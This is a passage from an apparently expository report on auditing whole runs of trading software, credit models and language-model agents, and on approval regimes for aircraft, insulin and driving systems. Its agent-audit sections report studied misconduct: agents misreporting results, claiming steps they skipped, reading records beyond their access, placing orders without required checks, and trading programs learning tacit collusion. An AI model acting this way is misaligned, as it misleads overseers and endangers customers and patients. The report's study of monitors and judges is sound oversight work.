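The count also discards the order of events. Suppose the only four exceptions of the year fall on four successive days. The model stays in the green zone, although a correct model with independent days would produce such a run about once in 400,000 years. The most likely explanation is that the model reacts too slowly when markets become volatile. Statistical tests can detect this kind of clustering. One that Peter Christoffersen published in 1998 checks whether an exception makes another more likely on the following day. It is a simple trajectory-level check that needs only data the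 bank already has.

Counting exceptions also doesn't measure the size of each loss. A loss of $10.1 million and a loss of $460 million both count as one exception, so a good score over 250 days gives little protection against a program that goes wrong in a single morning.

### Limits that act on orders

Securities regulators therefore also require controls on the orders themselves, whatever model or person produced them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule in 2010, which requires any broker that sends orders to an exchange, or lets customers send them under its name, to check them before they leave. The checks must block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital threshold, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these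 checks, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

The EU's equivalent regulation, RTS 6, has applied since January 2018 and is more detailed. Before using a trading algorithm, firms must test it in an environment separate from the live market. They then introduce it with limits on, for example, the number of instruments, the value of orders and the number of trading venues. Each year they review their systems and test them at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. Staff must monitor each algorithm's trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of an event. Firms also need a kill function that immediately cancels all their unexecuted orders.

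These controls differ in how much of a trajectory they cover:

| Control | What it measures | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Price limit | One order's price against the market | A long series of sensibly priced orders |
| Maximum order size or value | One order | A huge position built from small orders |
| Message limit | The number of messages in a period | Harmful orders sent at a normal rate |
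| Execution throttle (RTS 6) | How often a strategy has repeated | A large loss within the permitted repeats |
| Credit or capital threshold | Total exposure over many orders | Losses on positions below the threshold |
| Kill function | Nothing; a person or an alarm must trigger it | Losses on positions the firm already holds |

These controls all work like runtime assurance for a learned controller. The limits on single orders are the easiest to build, but they provide the least information about a run of orders.

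### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The American broker Knight Capital demonstrated this on 1 August 2012 with software that contained no learned component. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm gives a full account.

Knight's order router took a large "parent" order from a customer and sent smaller "child" orders to the market until it had filled the parent. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 engineers moved the code that counted how much of each parent order the router had filled, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked afterwards. In July 2012 they installed new software that reused the signal which had once activated Power Peg, but they missed one of the eight servers.

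When the market opened, the signal triggered Power Peg on the eighth server. The server kept sending child orders because the function no longer registered when parent orders had been filled. In response, engineers removed the new software from the other seven servers, which made those run Power Peg as well.

In about 45 minutes, the router handled 212 customer orders and made over four million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The firm lost more than $460 million, which nearly destroyed it.

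The average trade was for about 100 shares and accounted for about $115 of the loss. No limit on the size of a single order would have stopped it, and a person reading a random sample of the trades would have found most of them unremarkable. The fault was in the relation between orders. If $F_i$ is the number of shares traded for customer order $i$ and $Q_i$ is the number the customer wanted, the router broke a very simple requirement:

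$$\mathbf{G}\,(F_i \le Q_i)$$

A monitor for this rule would have flagged the first overfilled order. It would have needed its own count of the trades, because the router's count had stopped working.

Other checks could also have caught the problem. In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of all trading while prices moved by more than 5%. If the rule that capped the share-selling program at a tenth of market volume had been applied to each stock, it would have flagged all 75. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but had not connected the limit to any automatic block. At that morning's average pace, the account passed its limit in under a second.

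The market access rule was already in force, so Knight's loss is better evidence of poor compliance than of a missing rule. The SEC fined the firm $12 million. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Knight lost about $170,000 a second on average, so it would have lost about $850,000 in the five seconds that RTS 6 allows for an alert, before anyone had decided what to do. After stopping the router, Knight still held the positions, which it sold to Goldman Sachs at a discount.

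Model risk management probably would not have caught the danger in Power Peg. The software followed fixed rules and estimated nothing, so it would not be a model under SR 26-2, and that guidance covers banks, not brokers like Knight. The OCC's example of a simple agent with permission to start transactions describes Power Peg much better.

The same kind of failure would be harder to diagnose in a learned trading program, but the requirement that trades not exceed the customer's order is just as easy to state and check.

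### Traders that learn to hold back

Some harmful behaviour does not breach any limit on a single firm. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated markets in which several trading programs learned by reinforcement learning, and found that the programs learned to earn more than they would have in a competitive market. The programs had no agreement, could not communicate and were not instructed to cooperate.

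A simplified example shows why holding back is profitable. Suppose two traders both know that a share is worth $1.20 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by one cent. Both pay the final price.

| | Shares each buys | Price rise | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 40,000 | $0.80 | $16,000 |
| Both hold back | 30,000 | $0.60 | $18,000 |
| One breaks ranks | 45,000 and 30,000 | $0.75 | $20,250 and $13,500 |

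If both compete, neither can do better by changing its order alone. If both hold back, each earns $2,000 more, but either could gain a further $2,250 by placing a larger order once. They will therefore keep holding back only if something discourages larger orders. When both hold back, investors who sell to them receive 20 cents less per share, and the price ends up further from the share's real value.

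Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways in which this restraint can persist. Their programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how profitable each action is in each situation and mostly chooses the one with the highest estimate. When other investors' random trading was slight, a program could infer from the price that a rival had bought too much. In the example, the price would rise by 75 cents instead of 60. The programs learned to respond by trading aggressively for a while, which made abandoning restraint unprofitable.

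With more random trading, prices no longer showed which program had traded more aggressively than the others, yet profits stayed high. The researchers attribute this to a bias in learning. When an aggressive order happens to lose a lot through bad luck, the program lowers its estimate of that order's value and stops trying it, so the estimate is never corrected. If an order does well by luck, the program repeats it and soon corrects the estimate. Programs with this bias all gradually come to trade cautiously. The researchers call this "artificial stupidity", to distinguish it from the punishments, which look deliberate.

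A validator at one firm would find nothing wrong. The program makes steady profits, its orders are smaller than a competitor's would be, and it obeys every limit. SR 26-2 does ask banks to consider aggregate risk, including interactions between models and shared assumptions, but a bank can assess this only for its own models. To measure collusion, an investigator needs the average profit $\bar{\pi}$ of all the traders over many runs, and must compare it with their profits under competition ($\pi_N$) and under perfect collusion ($\pi_M$):

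$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N}$$

A value of zero means competition and a value of one means perfect collusion. In a simulator, an investigator can also force one program to deviate and see whether the others retaliate. That test would expose the punishments but miss the shared bias, which involves no retaliation. In a real market nobody knows $\pi_N$, and only an exchange or a regulator has records of every firm's orders. Competition law offers little help because it generally applies to agreements or other coordination between firms.

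The main doubts are about whether the simulations are realistic. The simulated programs trade against each other for an enormous number of rounds in a market whose basic rules never change, and real markets rarely stay the same for that long. The programs are also few and use the same simple algorithm, whereas trading firms use varied methods, test them on past data and withdraw those that lose money. New competitors could also enter and compete away the excess profit. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel examined similar results for programs that set shop prices and concluded in 2022 that the algorithm's inner workings gave no immediate reason for alarm.

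The best field evidence comes from outside finance. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and inferred which had adopted pricing software from changes in how they set prices. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only where both appeared to have adopted it. Petrol stations are far fewer and easier to watch than traders in a large market, so collusion between learned traders seems most plausible in thinly traded assets where a few firms use similar software, perhaps from the same supplier. Regulators have a reason to look there first, although nobody has shown that such collusion happens in a real financial market.

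### Credit scores and the missing outcomes

A credit score appears to be the financial counterpart of the retinal reader, with one applicant, one output and one decision. The high-risk requirements of the EU's AI Act will apply to credit scoring from December 2027, except for systems that detect financial fraud. Providers can assess their own compliance without a notified body. Lenders must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it, and a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision. Banks can meet some of these duties, such as those on quality management, through the internal governance that financial law already requires.

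EU data protection rules on automated decisions already apply to some credit scores. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. An agency therefore cannot always avoid the rules by leaving the final lending decision to a bank.

The law requires American lenders to give rejected applicants the specific reasons for the decision, however complicated the model. When the OCC announced SR 26-2, it also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models, so its advice on validating them now comes mainly from SR 26-2, which is not enforceable.

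Neither system fully deals with the feedback loop in lending. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose a model predicts that 20% of a group would default when the true figure is 8%, and the bank rejects them all. Outcomes analysis on approved loans cannot reveal the error, and retraining on those loans may preserve it. The intensive care model for transplant patients had a similar problem.

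A lender can break the loop by approving a small random sample of the people it would otherwise reject. If the model predicts 40 defaults among 200 such loans (20%) and only 16 occur, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 4% to 12%, which shows that the model overestimates the default rate for this group. The experiment costs the lender money if the model is right, and it can leave borrowers with debts they cannot repay, so the loans should be small.

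## Auditing the traces of language-model agents

American guidance on bank models does not cover agentic AI, so a bank that uses an AI agent must decide for itself what evidence to collect. The agent uses a language model to work through a task by calling tools, such as a database search or a payment form, and choosing each step based on earlier results. No known equations describe the agent's behaviour, so most of the evidence comes from records of what it did.

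An agent's trajectory is the ordered record of its messages, its tool calls, the results and any changes of state, for instance to an account or a patient's chart. Engineers usually call the logged version a trace. Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, write each step as

$$s_t = (a_t, \tau_t, \alpha_t, \omega_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the agent that acts (several may share a task), $\tau_t$ its stated reasoning, $\alpha_t$ its tool call and $\omega_t$ the result.

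A language-model agent acts in discrete steps, and a single call can empty an account, whereas a robot arm moves continuously and physics links each position to the next. Most agent tasks also have many valid paths. For example, a careful agent may read the bank's policy before or after the customer's record. Signal temporal logic can score a robot's reach as 10 centimetres from the limit, but there is no agreed measure of how close an agent's run came to a failure such as paying the wrong person, so a search for failing runs has little to guide it.

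### A right answer by a forbidden step

Suppose a hospital lets an agent order potassium only after it has read a blood result below 3.5. The patient's level is 3.2.

| Step | Careful run | Faulty run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the blood result: 3.2 | Orders the standard dose |
| 2 | Orders the standard dose | Reports that it has ordered potassium |
| 3 | Reports that it has ordered potassium | – |

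Both runs end with the same order and the same report, and the order is right for this patient. But the second agent might do the same for a patient whose potassium is already too high, and more could stop that patient's heart. A short temporal rule separates the two runs:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{order} \Rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\text{low result read})$$

The example follows a type of error planted by Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* The study started from correct runs in MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system, and made 416 faulty copies with one error each. It then compared the benchmark's own grader, a set of fixed rules, and six language models acting as judges. These are the shares of errors that each caught, for five of the eight types and overall:

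| Planted error | Benchmark's grader | Fixed rules | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped blood test | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Misreported value | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| Order reported but never placed | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| All 416 errors | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The fixed rules and the judges together caught 97%. The grader's high score depends on reference answers, which a hospital would not have for new patients. Real errors may also be harder to catch than planted ones, because several can occur in the same run.

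### Checking the outcome or the path

How much an outcome check misses depends on the task. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested three models on customer service for an airline and a shop. Between 27% and 78% of the runs the benchmark counted as successes had broken a rule, misinformed the customer or failed the customer in some other way. On a related airline benchmark, *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) found violations in only 1 of 152 successful runs in one set and 10 of 189 in another. That benchmark compares the final database with the expected one, so a forbidden change often makes the task fail. On another set of tasks, which includes banking, 71 of 570 successful runs contained a violation.

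These results can all be right. Cao and colleagues also counted false statements to customers, which leave no mark in a database. They used a language model to do the counting, and a manual review also found flaws in the benchmark, including tasks that did not allow for legitimate paths. An outcome check can detect forbidden changes to records, but it is poor at detecting skipped checks, forbidden reading or false statements.

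Comparing a trace with one reference path would catch a skipped blood test, but it would also penalize an agent that did the same work in another sensible order. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the comparison by having a language model draft several plans for the task and keeping only the steps and orderings that appear in most of them. The agent may do anything harmless between those steps. In the potassium example, the agent must have the blood result before placing the order, but it can read the patient's allergies at any point before then. The method's weakness is that it won't require a safety check that the model usually leaves out of its plans.

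### The same decision by different paths

Another approach is to run the same case several times. Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, gave two models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 100 invented financial cases, half of them compliance alerts and half data errors. Each model handled every case three times, and 570 of the 600 runs were usable. If $d_r$ is the decision in run $r$ and $N$ the number of runs, the agreement for one case is

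$$A = \frac{\max_y \, \#\{r : d_r = y\}}{N}$$

This is the share of runs that reached the most common decision. The same formula works for paths.

Decisions agreed 95% of the time for Terra and 94% for Sonnet. The order of tools agreed 69% and 67% of the time, respectively. When the comparison also included each tool's inputs and outputs, agreement fell to 52% and 45%. With three runs, the lowest possible value is 33%, when every run differs, so 45% is near the bottom of the scale.

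In one case, Sonnet called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and referred the problem to a person each time. In the first run, it searched the history of past fixes under a slightly different label and found nothing. In the other two, it found a record of 50 similar cases that had ended in a referral, so the first decision rested on less evidence. Sonnet also worded its reason for the referral differently each time, which exact matching counts as a different path. Reviewers can use low path agreement to decide where to look, but many of the differences may be harmless.

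Highly consistent verdicts can also be wrong. Khatchadourian also tested two gates, models that approve or withhold a banking agent's proposed action, on 108 constructed situations with known right answers. One gate repeated its verdict 98.7% of the time, but only 54.5% of its usable answers were correct. The other repeated its verdict 93.1% of the time and was correct 82.6% of the time. The more consistent gate never approved a forbidden action, but it approved a third of the proposals that lacked necessary evidence and blocked over a third of the permitted ones.

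Repeating a test is more informative when the measure is success. GPT-5 completed 79% of the shop tasks in Cao and colleagues' test, but only 58% of the tasks in all four attempts. If every task were equally hard and the attempts independent, the second figure would be 39%, so the model evidently completes some tasks reliably and others by luck. The best model can also differ between the two measures. On the 320 office and everyday tasks in Wu, Zhu and colleagues' *ClawTrack* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 passed the most tasks at least once in three attempts (76.4%), while Opus 4.8 passed the most in all three (51.1%). Success in every attempt matters more to an operator who will run each task only once.

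### A model judge on the maintenance floor

Badave and colleagues audited 225 traces from a simulation of industrial maintenance, in which specialised agents fetch sensor data, analyse it, identify likely faults and write work orders. Six models worked on 42 tasks. A human reviewer spent 8 to 12 minutes on each trace looking for "hallucinations", meaning reasoning or actions that the evidence, the task or the agent's role did not support. The reviewer did not see a model judge's verdict on the trace.

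Reviewers found at least one problem in 68.3% of the traces, ranging from 52% to 81% across models. The most common kind, at 38.5% of the total, was procedural, such as skipping a required step or claiming to have done it. One task asked whether the water flow in a cooling machine had been abnormal during a certain week. The analysis tool returned nothing, but the summarising agent reported that it had found anomalies, and someone who read only the answer would have had no reason to doubt it.

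The model judge caught 92% of the traces that reviewers had flagged, and 80% of its flags were correct. These figures overstate its ability because faulty traces were so common that a judge that flagged every trace would have been right 68% of the time. Of the 71 traces that reviewers considered clean, the judge flagged 36, or about half. It also missed most subtle errors, identifying only 4 of 21 faults of logic and 3 of 17 references to things that had never happened. Each trace had only one human label, so some of these disagreements may be the reviewer's mistakes.

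Judges distinguish faulty runs from correct ones much better when given the full trace. Ghafouri measured how much more often judges flagged a faulty run than its correct original. Judges given only the final answer flagged both about equally often, and wrongly flagged 56% of the correct runs. With the full trace, the difference rose to 75 percentage points and false alarms fell to 6%. But if only one run in 100 is faulty, just a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be genuine. Combining all six judges helped little because they tended to make the same mistakes, as redundant detectors do. One judge, trained specifically for medicine, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses.

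### Fixed checks in place of a judge

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) replaces the judge with a written contract for each question. The contract lists what the agent had to check, which documents it was allowed to see and up to what date. An ordinary program compares the trace with the contract, so the same trace always gets the same score. A developer can rerun the test after changing a model and know that any change in the score comes from the agent.

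Flynt tested one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 96 questions about an invented company. One question was whether anyone had created a certain page on a certain day. The agent said no and described a thorough search, but the page existed and the agent had never opened it. Two language models that read the agent's reply scored it 0.85 and 0.9, while GroundEval scored it 0. In another case, the agent had to work out what a personnel employee could have known, but it opened meeting transcripts that her role did not allow her to read, and GroundEval counted seven violations.

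This is weaker evidence against model judges than it first appears, because the two judges saw neither the trace nor the right answer. Ghafouri's results suggest that a judge does far better with the trace. All three of Flynt's worked examples also end in wrong answers, so an answer key would have caught them. On two of the three types of question, the same model scored higher without access to any documents than with it, including 0.49 against 0.36 on questions about whether something had happened. Either the tools misled the agent or the questions and scoring need work.

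Scoring methods differ in how heavily they penalize violations. GroundEval multiplies an agent's score by $(1-v)^2$, where $v$ is its rate of violations. An agent that breaks an access rule in 1% of its calls therefore loses only about 2% of its score, even if those calls expose a customer's medical records. ClawTrack instead sets the task score to zero after a severe violation, which is closer to how a safety requirement works.

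Fixed checks also find only the kinds of problems that someone anticipated. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used two sets of failed runs to test rules that check each step's output for signs of trouble. The rules flagged 57% of one set and 31% of the other. Adding a model judge raised these figures to at least 95% and 72%. Because every run had failed, the test could not measure false alarms.

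### Harm on the way to the right diagnosis

The closest clinical counterpart is Chen, Jiang and colleagues' *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026). They replayed 300 cases, including 96 admissions to a Chinese heart department, and revealed the evidence in the order doctors could have known it. At each stage, an AI system had to recommend tests and treatment and say whether to send the patient home. They tested seven systems on the Chinese cases and four on the rest.

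A model judge rated every decision for potential harm. Annotators with clinical backgrounds then rated a random sample of 300 complete runs, three people to each decision, and senior physicians settled the widest disagreements. The researchers had sampled some kinds of run more heavily than others, so they gave each run $j$ a weight $w_j$, the inverse of its chance of selection. Let $E_j$ be 1 if the final diagnosis was acceptable and $U_j$ be 1 if the run contained a decision with moderate or severe potential harm. The share of correct diagnoses reached by an unsafe route is then

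$$\frac{\sum_j w_j E_j U_j}{\sum_j w_j E_j}$$

The figure was 55% for the Chinese hospital (95% interval 43% to 67%), 76% for American hospital records and 40% for a set of published cases. The most common fault was leaving out an urgent action. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 92% of its runs at the Chinese hospital, but 35% of those runs were unsafe along the way.

No patient received these recommendations, and the replay did not simulate their effects. If a system asked for a test that the real doctors had not ordered, it got no result, and a bad recommendation did not make the patient worse. Raters also disagreed about which decisions were unsafe. The judge called 50% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians. Their agreement was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. In a separate pilot, agreement among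 ten annotators was only 0.16.

Chen and colleagues also tested how the system responds when someone catches an error. Telling it only to reconsider fixed 25% of first errors, while explaining the problem and the right action fixed 74%. But a new, unrelated unsafe decision followed within the next two stages after 30% of the explained corrections, compared with 20% of the bare rejections. A reviewer who confirms that one error was fixed therefore still needs to check the rest of the run.

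*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap on a narrower task, auditing old patient records. The 16 systems answered between 65% and 76% of questions correctly. Counting only correct answers reached without a prohibited shortcut lowered the scores by 5 to 15 percentage points and changed the ranking.

### Whether the record shows what happened

A trace usually includes the agent's stated reasoning, which may not reflect what led to the action and can also mislead the checker. In one of Khatchadourian's tests, a gate had to decide on a customer referral after the offer had expired. It approved 18 of 20 requests when they included the agent's reasoning, and 1 of 20 when they did not. This was a single selected task, and removing the reasoning also shortened the input. But Ghafouri also found that showing judges the reasoning brought no overall benefit and made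 them worse at catching misreported values. The review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) recommends judging actions, tool results and sources instead. That seems right when a trace is used as evidence of safety, although stated reasoning can still help an engineer find where a run went wrong.

A log of actions can also be incomplete. Khatchadourian deleted either the first tool call or all tool calls from the logs of 48 runs, then measured path agreement again. It stayed at 100% because every copy of a case now had the same gap. A check for required tools detected half of the damaged logs, and comparison with a separate record, made as each tool finished, detected all of them. Both records came from the same program, so a fault in that program could affect both. A bank would do better to compare the agent's log with the payment system's own record, for the same reason that a monitor at Knight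 Capital would have needed its own count of trades. Even a complete log of calls omits any evidence a developer pasted into the agent's instructions before the run.

### Which checks could support a safety claim

Checking a complete, independently recorded trace against fixed rules is the strongest candidate for assurance evidence, because anyone can inspect the rules, rerun them and see which requirement each one covers. An outcome check can support a claim about completed work or the final state of a database. Agreement between repeated runs is better suited to finding cases for review. Whether a trace matches a single reference path is poor evidence that the agent acted correctly or incorrectly.

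A model judge can contribute if its error rates are known. If it catches a fraction $S$ of the runs that break a requirement, and reviewers correctly dismiss its false alarms, the $3/n$ rule for $n$ runs without a real violation becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{nS}$$

With 3,000 runs and a perfect check, the limit is one in 1,000. It rises to one in 350 for misreported values, because a majority vote among Ghafouri's judges caught only 35% of them. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, people would also have to review about 90 harmless runs. But the 35% comes from errors planted in one simulated hospital, and nobody knows what $S$ is for the errors agents make in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues' method avoids depending on $S$ by having clinicians rate a random sample and using their ratings to correct the judge's figures. This is expensive, though, and disagreements among the clinicians affect the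 corrected figures.

The formula also requires the $n$ runs to be a random sample from a stated population of tasks. Benchmark authors mostly choose or invent tasks to be varied or difficult, so failure rates on benchmarks do not carry over to a particular bank or hospital. Running 100 cases 30 times each gives 3,000 traces but covers only 100 cases. A developer could fix the versions of the model, tools and instructions, then draw tasks at random from a month of real requests. The resulting claim would hold for that month's mix of tasks and that version of the agent.

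## Where approval processes accept trajectory evidence

Regulators of aircraft, medical devices, banks and cars already use evidence about whole runs. Each has had to decide where the runs come from and what counts as a pass, and none relies on the runs alone.

### Simulated encounters between aircraft

Airliners carry a system that tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers wrote the rules of the established system, TCAS II version 7.1, by hand. For its successor, ACAS Xa, a computer calculated the best advice for each situation from a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots behave. ACAS Xa is not a neural network (the networks in the proofs described earlier were prototypes for its sister system, ACAS Xu), but it raises a similar problem because nobody can review all of its advice line by line.

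EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compares the two systems in European traffic. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, collected 12 million flight hours of radar data from nine countries. A model that generates new encounters takes its statistics from about 23,000 close encounters in those data. The model's design follows one that MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2008) built for American airspace. Such models are Bayesian networks, which record how likely each feature of an encounter is given the others (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, *em overview*).

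A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. In this form of rare-event simulation, every generated pair passes within 500 feet horizontally, so whether they nearly collide depends only on their difference in height. The nine million encounters last about 70 seconds each, or 175,000 hours in all, but they represent the close encounters in about 30 billion flight hours.

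EUROCONTROL ran the same encounters with each system. The main measure was the risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\text{near mid-air collisions with the system}}{\text{near mid-air collisions without it}}$$

The numerator includes collisions that the system causes as well as those it fails to prevent. Without a system, the encounters represented 3,835 near-collisions. With TCAS, the number was 4.9% of that, or about 188. With ACAS Xa, it was between 3.7% and 4.2%, or about 142 to 161, depending on whether the other aircraft broadcast its position. When both aircraft had a system but one pilot ignored its advice, the ratio was 3.9% with TCAS and 2.1% with ACAS Xa.

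The criteria came from SESAR, a European research programme, which in 2015 asked for a risk ratio at least 5% lower than TCAS's, both overall and in each altitude band. ACAS Xa met seven of the ten top-priority criteria at least in part. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system, the risk ratio rose from 0.36% to as much as 0.46%. ACAS Xa also gave an alert in 85% of very close encounters, against a target of 95%.

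SESAR had called these criteria "showstoppers", yet EUROCONTROL recommended approval. It reasoned that the overall benefit was far larger than the loss in one band, that the missing alerts did not raise the collision risk, and that SESAR had written the criteria to guide development. This judgement is defensible, and the criteria allowed a marginal loss in one band. But developers have less reason to meet a criterion if they know assessors may waive it.

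The simulations mainly tested the logic that chooses the advice. The software that tracks other aircraft was tested separately, on tens of thousands of flight hours rather than billions. EUROCONTROL pointed to two recent tracking bugs in TCAS equipment that took more than a year to detect and correct, and asked for ACAS Xa to be monitored for as long as it is in use. Manufacturers also have to show that their own versions of the software work. EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2023-04* (2023) also proposed an equipment standard and installation requirements, which EASA would adopt through separate decisions.

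EASA's *Opinion No 03/2024* (2024) cited the completed European validation as one reason to change the law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) then allowed large aeroplanes to carry ACAS Xa instead of TCAS. The permission does not cover ACAS Xo, a variant for special operations, because nobody had assessed it for European airspace.

Sybert Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, objects that validation of this kind takes too little account of sensor errors and differences between pilots. EUROCONTROL's standard pilot always reacts to the first instruction after five seconds with the same acceleration. The only alternative in the study was a pilot who does nothing, so it left out pilots who respond late or too gently. With the largest sensor errors the equipment standard allows, ACAS Xa performed 39% worse than TCAS in the 5,000 to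 13,500 foot band against aircraft that did not broadcast their position (at 94% confidence).

### Virtual patients for insulin controllers

An artificial pancreas is a closed-loop insulin system for people with type 1 diabetes. A sensor measures glucose every few minutes, and a controller uses the readings to set an insulin pump's dose. Too much insulin can cause a seizure or death hours later, so a dose that looks reasonable by itself may be dangerous on top of earlier doses. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* likewise argues that software tests can check each function and interface but not how the whole algorithm interacts with a patient's metabolism.

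In 2008 the FDA accepted the UVA/Padova simulator, developed by the universities of Virginia and Padova, as a substitute for animal trials of insulin controllers. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* describes its 300 virtual patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. Each patient is a set of values for quantities such as insulin sensitivity, drawn from distributions that describe real patients. The simulator adds sensor and pump errors. Developers choose the meals and connect their own controller.

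Simulating one day takes under two seconds per patient, according to *Diabetes Technology*, so all 300 patients take about ten minutes. The usual measures are the shares of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre and below 70. The FDA accepted the simulator, not any particular controller, so its acceptance set no general pass mark. The simulator replaced only animal trials, and controllers still had to be tested in people. *Diabetes Technology* warns that good simulated results do not guarantee good results in patients. Simulations can rule out bad designs and test extreme situations. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* lists some that would be unethical or impractical to try on people, such as lost sensor data and large calibration errors.

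Simulating more days does not add patients. If a controller harmed none of the 300 simulated patients, even over a simulated year, the $3/n$ rule would still give an upper bound of about 1% on the share of patients it harms. That bound assumes that the 300 are a fair sample and that the simulator is accurate.

*A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* reports that the 2008 version of the simulator underestimated low blood sugar, the main danger of too much insulin, and that its developers revised it in 2013. In both versions, the same meal had the same effect at breakfast and dinner. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that a 2017 version added changes in insulin sensitivity over the day. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* notes that the simulator does not model exercise, which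 can lower glucose sharply. Because the FDA still required human trials, a controller that looked safe only because of such errors had to be tested on patients under supervision before it reached the market.

### Bank stress tests

A supervisory stress test projects how a bank would fare in a hypothetical recession. Each year the Federal Reserve writes a scenario that sets values for unemployment, house prices and other quantities over several years. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by a third. The Federal Reserve applied its own models to data from 22 large banks and projected their losses, income and capital over nine quarters. Many large banks must also run their own models on such scenarios.

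The measure is the bank's capital as a percentage of its assets, weighted by risk. What counts is the lowest value $c$ reaches in the nine quarters, so the test resembles a requirement in signal temporal logic, with time in quarters:

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,9]}\,(c \ge 4.5\%)$$

The 4.5% figure is the regulatory minimum. Since 2020 the result has also set how much extra capital a bank must hold, so it works more as a graded requirement than as a pass or fail, much like the yellow zone for value-at-risk models. The extra amount is the fall from the starting ratio to the lowest one, plus a year of planned dividends, and is never less than 2.5%. If a bank's ratio falls from 12% to 9% and its dividends would take another 0.5%, it must hold 3.5% on top of the 4.5%, or 8% in all.

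Testing a bank against one main scenario a year shows whether it would survive that particular recession, but cannot give a probability of failure. Passing the test does not mean that the bank's models are approved, so a bank that uses a learned model to predict defaults must still validate it. Supervisors also examine how the bank plans its capital, and they test large trading banks against an additional sudden market shock.

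The American mortgage firms Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were still passing an earlier stress test, required by law, shortly before the government took them over in September 2008. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen later found that the regulator had left the model's parameters unchanged for years as lending changed, and that the test's house price scenario was too mild. Running the same model more times would still have made the firms look safe.

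### Scenario tests for automated driving

UN vehicle regulations contain some of the most explicit pass rules for a run. Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that steer and brake themselves within a motorway lane. One scenario is a slower car that cuts in ahead. The automated car must avoid a collision if the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the time to collision, as it enters the lane, is greater than

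$$\frac{v}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds}$$

Here $v$ is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term allows for braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the second is a reaction time. At a difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. If the other car cuts in closer than that, a crash does not break this rule.

The newest UN rules, drafted for a vote in June 2026, cover automated driving systems much more broadly. No short list of formulas could describe every situation these vehicles meet, so the scenarios come from the system's operational design domain. The general standard is that the vehicle should drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The rules do not specify how many simulated runs are enough. Manufacturers need to justify the scenarios they select in a safety case, and assessors can choose their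 own.

Simulation is one part of the evidence. Assessors also audit how the manufacturer manages safety, watch the vehicle on a test track and on public roads, and check that the simulator is credible. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report safety problems. This arrangement suits a learned controller better than a fixed list of tests, which developers could train the system to pass. It also gives the assessor more discretion, because "competent and careful" does not translate directly into a number.

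### What makes a simulator credible

The standards body ASME published V&V 40 in 2018 to help medical device makers decide how far to trust a computer model. Makers first state the question the model will help answer and its role in answering it. They then judge the risk of relying on the model, which depends on how much it influences the decision and how much harm a wrong decision would do. Higher risk calls for better evidence about the model. Human trials reduced the UVA/Padova simulator's influence on the final decision. A company that wanted to skip those trials would need far stronger evidence for the same simulator.

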